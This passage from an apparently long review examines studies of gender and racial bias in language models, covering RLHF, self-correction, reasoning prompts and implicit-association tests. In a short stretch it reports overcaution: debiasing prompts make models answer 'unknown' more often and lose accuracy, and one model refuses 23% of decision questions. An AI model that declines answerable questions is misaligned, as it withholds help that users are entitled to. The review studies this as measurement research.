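| 50 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

In each row, the larger model is more biased. In each column, more RLHF reduces bias, but by much more at 175B (0.12) than in the smaller model (0.01), partly because the smaller model's score starts at 0.01 and can hardly fall. Someone choosing between two finished chatbots needs to compare scores across a row, while a developer deciding how long to train needs to compare them down a column.

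The study has no model without RLHF, so it can't show the full effect of RLHF at any size. Suppose the first 50 steps had raised the 175B model's score from 0.10 to 0.30, and the next 950 had lowered it to 0.18. RLHF would then have increased bias overall, even though every comparison in the study showed a decrease. There is no sign that this happened, but the largest models could already follow detailed instructions about pronouns after 50 steps, so the early steps may have changed them considerably.

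### Pronouns after more training

Winogender, the study's only test specific to gender, gave quite different results. With the plain prompt, the correlation between the models' use of female pronouns and women's share of each occupation was about 0.6 at every size. (The caption of the study's main figure gives a value nearer 0.5.) Asking for an answer without gender stereotyping lowered the correlation only in models with 22B parameters or more. When the 175B model also reasoned in writing, the correlation came close to zero. The model mostly chose "their", and otherwise chose "her" and "his" about equally often, although the prompt included no instruction to do either.

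The researchers also told the models which probabilities to use, such as a 90% chance of a female pronoun for a nurse. The 175B model's correlation then rose to nearly 1. A large model could therefore follow whichever of two conflicting standards of fairness the prompt specified.

More RLHF had no clear effect on the correlation at any model size, with any prompt. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the task was so easy that further training couldn't improve the models' performance. This explanation is not very convincing, because the correlation doesn't measure how well a model performs the task, and a correlation of 0.6 is well short of both 0 and 1. It seems at least as likely that the human feedback rarely favored one pronoun over another.

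Longer training did affect pronouns in a way that the correlation did not show. The models tended to put all their probability on either female or male pronouns, which the researchers attribute to falling entropy. For example, after 300 steps, the 175B model still preferred neutral pronouns when it reasoned about bias, but it gave almost no probability to female pronouns in any occupation. The correlation was zero, which the researchers attribute mainly to noise. It had been similar after 50 steps, when the model wrote "her" about as often as "his".

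More RLHF also changed the results of the study's test for racial bias in law school admissions. After 50 steps of RLHF, the 175B model given the request was 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. The gap closed at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favored Black students by 10 points. If a similar overcorrection happened with gender, a score that ignores the direction of bias would fall and then rise. The amount of RLHF mattered most in models above 22B, so the rise might appear only in large models.

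### Whether self-correction requires 22B parameters

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. They believe it depends on the ability to follow instructions and the ability to understand concepts such as stereotyping. Neither ability necessarily requires a particular number of parameters, and developers have since become much better at training small models.

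Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested the threshold on seven models from 355M to 70B parameters. They used Winogender and four BBQ categories, none of them gender. On Winogender, they counted an answer as fair if it began with "they", "their" or "them". The request improved the results of every model from 3.8B upward. It didn't help a 1B model, and two smaller GPT-2 models couldn't answer in the right format.

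Phi-3, the 3.8B model, did better on BBQ than Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, both with and without the request. The researchers credit its safety training. This is good evidence that 22B is not a general minimum, but it doesn't show that the minimum is 3.8B. Only one model was that size, and the smaller ones came from different families with different training.

Some of this self-correction may simply be the models following instructions. When prompted to use "they", every model from 3.8B upward got a perfect score on Winogender. When prompted to give biased answers, Llama 2 7B and 70B became more biased on every test. The effect of written reasoning depended more on model size. Only the 70B model did better on all the tests when it reasoned in writing than when it was only asked to avoid bias.

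*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that small models (1B to 8B parameters) can correct an answer without recognizing what was wrong with it. When a model had avoided a gender stereotype on BBQ, the researchers asked it a yes-or-no question about whether a related text stereotyped a particular group. The answers were correct in only 66.6% of cases, while guessing would be right about half the time.

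They also fine-tuned models on short texts about BBQ situations. Removing the sentence that named the stereotype usually improved self-correction, while removing the one that described how to act made it much worse. The models seem to have relied more on a learned response to this kind of prompt than on an understanding of stereotypes.

Researchers disagree about how much self-correction changes a model's internal representations. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the view that self-correction is superficial, citing earlier evidence that it barely reduces the immoral content in those representations. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that self-correction prompts steer the representations in interpretable directions. Both could be true if a prompt changes how the model uses a stereotype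 without removing it. In that case, the stereotype could return whenever a user leaves out the prompt.

### Whether reasoning models still need the request

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, which might make a separate request to avoid bias unnecessary. Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, compared three such models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones of the same size. On ambiguous BBQ questions about all groups, the reasoning models did worse:

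| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reasoning | Bias, ordinary | Bias, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9% | 84.3% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% | 78.9% | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7% | 91.7% | 1.0 | 5.2 |

The two kinds of model also differ in their training data and alignment methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Among the Qwen models, bias was lower at 32B than at 7B in both columns, whereas in Anthropic's 2023 experiment it rose in models larger than 22B. In newer models, understanding a question may already lead more often to the answer "unknown" than to a stereotype.

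Turning off the reasoning raised the 7B reasoning model's bias from 6.6 to 13.1 and lowered its accuracy from 84.3% to 26.1%. A more specific request worked better. Luo and colleagues had the models check their reasoning for two common errors: repeating a stereotype as a justification and inventing details to support it. Bias then fell from 6.6 to 3.3 in the 7B Qwen model and from 7.9 to 4.0 in the Llama model.

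Requests like this can make a model too cautious. On questions where the text supplied the answer, the extra check lowered accuracy by 1.9 points in the Qwen model and 1.4 in the Llama model. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that accuracy on such questions dropped sharply with other debiasing prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, accuracy on these questions was highest with the plain prompt and lowest with written reasoning. A model's bias score on ambiguous questions may therefore fall partly because it answers "unknown" more often in general.

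In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning alone didn't reliably reduce gender bias. They added "Let's think step by step" to ambiguous questions from four benchmarks. Llama 8B improved on BBQ, answering "unknown" 76% of the time instead of 43%. But on StereoSet, the share of "unknown" answers from Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 78% to 69%. Unlike Anthropic's reasoning prompt, this one didn't mention bias, which may be why it helped less consistently.

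Their results without the added sentence also allow a comparison of two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The "lean" below is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones, among answers other than "unknown". Multiplying it by how often the model gave such answers produces a score on the same scale as BBQ's:

| Gender questions | Answers other than "unknown", 7B → 32B | Lean, 7B → 32B | Scaled score, 7B → 32B |
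|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 1.5% → 0.1% | 0.12 → −1 | 0.002 → −0.001 |
| SocioEconomicQA | 4.7% → 2.9% | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| StereoSet | 18.4% → 21.6% | 0.66 → 0.75 | 0.12 → 0.16 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 29.4% → 8.0% | 0.01 → 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.03 |

The larger model leaned further toward stereotypes on three of the four tests, but it also answered "unknown" more often on three of them, so the scaled scores show no consistent trend. The lean of −1 on BBQ probably comes from about three answers.

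Several newer models have so little measured gender bias on BBQ that a request could hardly improve their scores. Claude 4, for example, scored 0.0 on the gender category in *HALF*. But low bias on BBQ doesn't guarantee low bias on other tests. QwQ, a reasoning model about the size of Qwen 32B, answered "unknown" to 97% of the BBQ gender questions but to only 64% of those from StereoSet. After examining the models' written reasoning, Pearman and colleagues suggest that some improvements come from familiarity with the dataset. Developers and researchers have used BBQ since 2021, so a newer model may recognize its questions and give the expected answer, "unknown".

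## Fourth explanation: direct and indirect tests diverge as models grow

A chatbot may reject the claim that women belong at home but still write a story in which the wife does the housework. According to the fourth explanation, preference training teaches models to reject openly stated stereotypes but leaves the associations behind them mostly intact. Larger models would recognize more of the stated stereotypes but would also have absorbed more associations from their training text, so bias would fall with size on direct tests and rise on indirect ones.

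Readers could easily mistake this divergence for a reversal with size, which requires the same score to fall in small models and rise in large ones. Someone who read one study that gave small models a direct test and another that gave large models an indirect test might conclude that training helps small models and harms large ones.

### Two questions about gender and work

A direct test asks the model whether it agrees that men are connected to careers and women to family. An indirect test gives it the names Julia and Ben and a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office", and asks it to write one of the names after each word.

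Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this indirect question from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the score counts its pairings instead:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{family words given to Julia}}{\text{all family words}} + \frac{\text{career words given to Ben}}{\text{all career words}} - 1$$

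The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype and averages 0 if the model chooses at random. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities words and "boy" after five of seven science words, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The same model correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of ambiguous BBQ questions.

Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models moderately associated women with home, the humanities and powerlessness. Larger models also tended to have more implicit bias. For example, the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 had more than the 7B version. But the study covered only finished models, so it cannot show whether preference training contributed to this trend.

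### Explicit and implicit bias from 1B to 405B

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind WinoBias, measured both kinds of bias with nearly the same sentence. In the indirect version, the model fills the two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" from a shuffled list of five female and five male names. An answer counts as stereotyped only if both names fit the stereotype. In the direct version, "men" and "women" fill the blanks, and the model rates its agreement on a five-point scale. Each score is the share of stereotyped answers in 200 trials.

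To study the effect of size, the researchers tested base Llama models from 1B to 405B parameters. Explicit bias fell as the models grew, reaching 0.03 at 405B, while implicit bias rose to about 0.72. These figures are not specific to gender.

The explicit and indirect scores are on different scales. A model that always answers "neutral" has an explicit score of 0. On the indirect test, a model that picks two different names at random scores 5/10 × 5/9, or 0.28, and one that always picks a woman and a man in random order scores 0.50. A small model could therefore move from 0.28 to 0.50 just by learning that the sentence calls for one woman and one man. The 405B model's lean toward stereotypes is better described as 22 points above an even split than as 72 points above zero.

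These were base models, so the trend also provides no evidence about preference training. It doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and the largest Llama 3 models on 15 trillion.

Zhao and colleagues studied preference training separately by applying DPO to the 1B and 3B models with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Explicit bias fell to almost nothing, while implicit bias stayed within a stable range. The fourth explanation predicts this pattern, but two such small models cannot show whether the effect depends on size. The result also conflicts with the increase in agreement that Li and colleagues found with data from the same collection. This may be because Li and colleagues' training began with SFT, which Zhao and colleagues do not describe using, and included conversations that people had rated for helpfulness.

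The largest model doesn't clearly fit the explanation either. Averaged over the six stereotypes in the study, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.03 for explicit bias and 0.72 for implicit bias, while the post-trained version scored 0.21 and 0.68. Post-training seems to have raised explicit bias and left implicit bias about the same. The comparison is rough because a base model may handle an agreement scale badly, but it doesn't support the idea that post-training suppresses stated stereotypes in very large models.

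Gender follows the overall pattern only in part. These are average scores for the six finished models in the study:

| Stereotype | Implicit score | Explicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Gender and science or arts | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Race and good or bad | 0.36 | 0.01 |

In every model, implicit scores were higher than explicit ones for all three gender stereotypes. But the models rejected stated stereotypes about gender and occupation much less reliably than those about race. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the occupation stereotypes in 55% of trials. The researchers chose the occupations from US labor statistics, so a model could agree because the sentence accurately describes who does each job.

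Other indirect tests give conflicting results on size. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) tested whether adding a stereotyped trait to a story shifted the characters' gender in the direction that psychological studies predict. Agreement with those studies rose with size across three DeepSeek-R1 models, from 7B, where it was not clearly better than chance, to 32B and then 70B. The 70B model is built on Llama and the other two on Qwen, so size may not be the cause. By contrast, the Winogender correlation in the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues did not rise with size.

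### Race before and after post-training

The closest controlled comparison concerns race. Sun, Mao and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with Meta's post-trained version in *Aligned but Blind* (2025). They wrote 9,232 prompts in which the direct and indirect questions match closely in length, wording and content. An indirect prompt asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A direct prompt asks how strongly it agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet".

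| Llama 3 70B | Base | Post-trained | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, so a lower temperature alone could not have caused the increase in implicit bias, but better understanding of the task could have. Suppose the base model had the same associations as the post-trained model but understood only a third of the indirect prompts and answered the rest at random. It would then give stereotyped answers about 64% of the time, as it actually did.

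Sun and colleagues propose a different cause. They argue that when the context is ambiguous, the post-trained model interprets "black" and "white" as colors rather than races, so it doesn't apply what it learned about racial stereotypes. When they replaced the two words with names associated with Black and white people, the model's implicit bias was only 38.5%. Zhao and colleagues also used names in their race test, and their average of 0.36 is similarly low.

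To check how the model interpreted "black" and "white", the researchers used its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the model. They took the activations for the two words from an indirect prompt and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word refers to race or color. The score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". In Llama 3 8B, it was 0.188 after post-training and −0.022 in the base model, so only the post-trained model leaned clearly toward color. With names, the post-trained model scored −0.345, a strong lean toward race.

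If the model is biased because it overlooks race, making race more prominent should reduce the bias. The researchers tried this in the post-trained 8B model:

- Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%.
- Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treat the words as races lowered it to 42.4%.
- Fine-tuning only the early layers had almost the same effect on implicit bias, and lowered explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%.

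These experiments are good evidence that the model's reading of the two words affects its answers, but they don't show that the mechanism gets stronger with size. Post-trained Llama 3 had much less explicit bias at 70B than at 8B (8.1% compared with 61.1%), but implicit bias was above 90% at both sizes.

### Whether the same mechanism could affect gender

Names such as Julia and Ben leave little doubt about gender, just as the names in the race test left little doubt about race. If the same mechanism applied to gender, implicit bias should be low in gender tests that use names. But the finished 405B model scored 0.78 on career and family in the test by Zhao and colleagues, so overlooking an ambiguous word probably doesn't explain high scores on this kind of gender test. Developers may also have trained models to be more careful with names that signal race than with names that signal gender.

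Occupations are a better candidate because a word like "nurse" doesn't state a gender, so a model might write "she" without treating the sentence as related to gender. Sun and colleagues suggest studying how post-training changes the links between occupations and gendered words, compared with links to other attributes such as education. They acknowledge that "nurse" is not ambiguous in the way "black" is.

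Models that take images as input offer a partial parallel. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. For occupations such as florist and hairdresser, the models' middle layers leaned toward female words, but this lean shrank or disappeared before the output. The base version of Qwen2-VL 7B showed a milder form of the same loss, so post-training had strengthened an existing pattern. When the researchers gave the model only the names of female-stereotyped occupations, the female lean grew in the late layers instead, so the pattern may not apply to text.

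### Little change in an 8B model

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues obtained a different result on race when they trained models themselves. Their *Aligning to What?* (2025) uses a test from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which never mentions race. The model reads a message in African American English ($x_i$) or Standard American English ($y_i$), and the researchers record how probable it makes a trait $t$, such as "lazy", as a description of the writer. When the two versions have the same meaning, the association score is

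$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

A positive score means the model links the trait more with African American English. The researchers call this covert bias. They measure overt bias by naming the racial group instead.

Training Llama 3 8B with DPO, with ORPO (another method that needs no reward model) or with RLOO (a form of RLHF) did not substantially change the overall pattern of covert bias, while overt bias changed more. The associations changed less when SFT came before DPO, with trait scores changing by an average of 0.053, compared with 0.175 without SFT. Training on other preference datasets or for three passes through the data also left the pattern largely intact.

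Sun and colleagues found a large increase in implicit racial bias, but they studied Meta's full post-training, which is much more extensive. Barnhart and colleagues used only LoRA and note that training all of a model's parameters might have a larger effect. Here are the three comparisons in order of size:

| Model | Indirect test | Training | Effect on indirect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Names, six stereotypes | DPO with LoRA | Roughly stable |
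| Llama 3 8B | Dialect | DPO, ORPO or RLOO with LoRA | Little change |
| Llama 3 70B | "Black" and "white" | Meta's full post-training | 64.1% → 91.4% |

The largest model also had the most training and was given a different test, so this result doesn't establish that the effect appears only in large models. Nor does it show a reversal with size, because implicit bias did not fall in the small models.

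### Gender bias that models encode but don't express

A model encodes gender bias if its activations link an occupation with a gender, and expresses it if the link appears in its answers. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) measured both with the same prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". It studied supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, using about 12,000 examples from GenderAlign and several bias benchmarks. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, all of which had already been post-trained.

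For expressed bias, they generated 60 continuations per occupation and computed

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_F - n_M}{n_F + n_M + n_N}$$

where the three counts are continuations about a woman, a man and a person of unstated gender. For encoded bias, they used pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction $v$ in the activations that separates female from male words. An occupation's encoded score is its average position along that direction, $\langle h, v\rangle$, where $h$ is the activation at the end of the prompt.

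In Llama, fine-tuning moved the expressed score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. Encoded scores also moved closer together across occupations, but they still differed by more than they would along a random direction. Fine-tuning weakened the encoded bias without removing it, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. The fine-tuned model's encoded scores also ranked occupations much as the original model's answers had. This differs from the blindness to race that Sun and colleagues describe, because the model still encoded the gender association.

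The researchers next tested whether the encoded information influences answers, by removing it from the activations:

$$\tilde h = h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

Their overall score for expressed bias measures how much occupations differ from one another, after allowing for a general lean toward women or men. For Llama, removing the gender direction lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.08. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, but an instruction to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s raised it back to 0.39. Removing the direction then lowered it to 0.11.

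The 1950s prompt is weak evidence of hidden bias, because a fair model should also know what gender roles were common then. Removing the gender direction gives stronger evidence, although it may affect how the model handles women and men in general as well as its stereotypes. The most worrying result involves ordinary requests, where fine-tuning lowered bias in short texts for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08 but did not lower it in bedtime stories.

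Post-training doesn't always separate the bias a model encodes from the bias it expresses. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared the two in BERT, Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and found the strongest correlation in the chat version (r = 0.55). All these models are small, so neither study shows whether the gap between encoded and expressed bias grows with size.

### Seven kinds of task

If the fourth explanation is right, finished models should have lower bias scores on direct tasks than on indirect ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, a study from the company Enkrypt AI, tested this with seven tasks and seven recent models. The tasks range from choosing which of two people should get a position to filling in a blank or continuing a story. The score is the share of stereotyped choices among the questions that a model answered, averaged here over nine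 kinds of bias:

| Model | Direct tasks | Indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1, no reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes on direct tasks and reproduce them on indirect ones. Their averages don't support this as a general rule, because four of the seven models scored higher on the direct tasks. This is partly because the score leaves out refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the decision questions, but chose the stereotyped option every time it answered.

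Scores also differ between the indirect tasks. Every model scored about 0.99 on filling in blanks, but 0.15 to 0.38 on choosing how a story continues. The models had to fill the blank with a social group, while the story task included a neutral option. The answer format may therefore affect scores more than how openly a question refers to a stereotype.

For gender, the average over all tasks was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.82 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. The study shows that bias depends on the task, but it has no base models, so it does not show that preference training causes the differences.

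### Objections to association tests

#### Forced choices

An association test usually requires an answer even when the model has no good reason to give one. In the study by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender when asked what the worker in a picture was doing. When the researchers asked the models to guess "male" or "female", all four called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. The researchers describe the forced choice as a controlled probe rather than something they expect in ordinary use.

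The objection doesn't apply equally to every indirect test. The models that Bouchouchi and colleagues studied could refer to an electrician as "they", but nearly always chose "he" before fine-tuning. *Silenced Biases* points out that allowing refusals creates the opposite problem, because evaluations can count a refusal as fairness when it only conceals a preference. The paper also warns that indirect questions written by hand may introduce their own biases.

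#### Tests designed for people

The original association test gives people little time to think, so their reactions may reveal associations they would reject on reflection. A model that reads a list of seven family words, seven career words and two names has no such time limit. It may treat the task as a puzzle whose obvious solution is to sort the words into two groups, and a larger model would probably be better at finding it. Scores could therefore rise with model size without any change in how models treat women and men.

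In some tests, the prompt comes close to requesting a stereotyped answer. Kumar and colleagues use a version that tells the model to assign two people to roles "based on common societal perceptions". A stereotyped answer to that request shows knowledge of what society believes, which even an unbiased model should have.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before they answer lowers some bias scores on the word association test. The test therefore doesn't measure a fixed property of a model, and results from models that answer immediately may not apply to the reasoning models many people now use.

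#### Knowledge that doesn't affect behavior

A model needs to link nurses with women to answer a question about who works in nursing. Finding that link in its activations doesn't show that the model will treat a male nurse unfairly. Bouchouchi and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that removing the gender direction changed what the model wrote. But their experiment looked at the gender of people in short texts, where a model has to draw on some association if it mentions gender at all, and didn't test decisions about real people.

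### From association scores to decisions

Bai and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that indirect scores relate to decisions. They had models write profiles of two people and then divide two tasks between them. For example, GPT-4 described Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then assigned one of them a wedding workshop and the other a management workshop. The models tended to give men the career workshops and leadership roles. Across the 21 stereotypes, word association scores predicted such decisions better than measures based on the models' internal representations of words.

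The link between associations and decisions is partly built into the design, because the researchers wrote the decisions to match the associations and both tasks require the model to divide two things between two people. Decision bias showed no relation to model size, even though implicit bias was higher in larger models. This seriously weakens the claim that large models are more harmful because their association scores are higher.

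Models' more ordinary decisions don't consistently match their association scores. Most of the recent models in the hiring studies slightly favored women, which is not what an association between men and careers would suggest. By contrast, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) found bias against women in salary advice. When users stated their sex and asked what salary to request for a job in Denver, the models often suggested substantially less to women.

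The same study found no such disadvantage on two other tasks. Telling a model to answer as a man or as a woman made almost no difference to its accuracy on a knowledge test. When models graded users' answers, every statistically significant difference favored women. The models accepted women's answers as correct more often, even when the answers were wrong. All three tasks stated the person's sex explicitly, so the split between direct and indirect tests cannot explain why their results differ.
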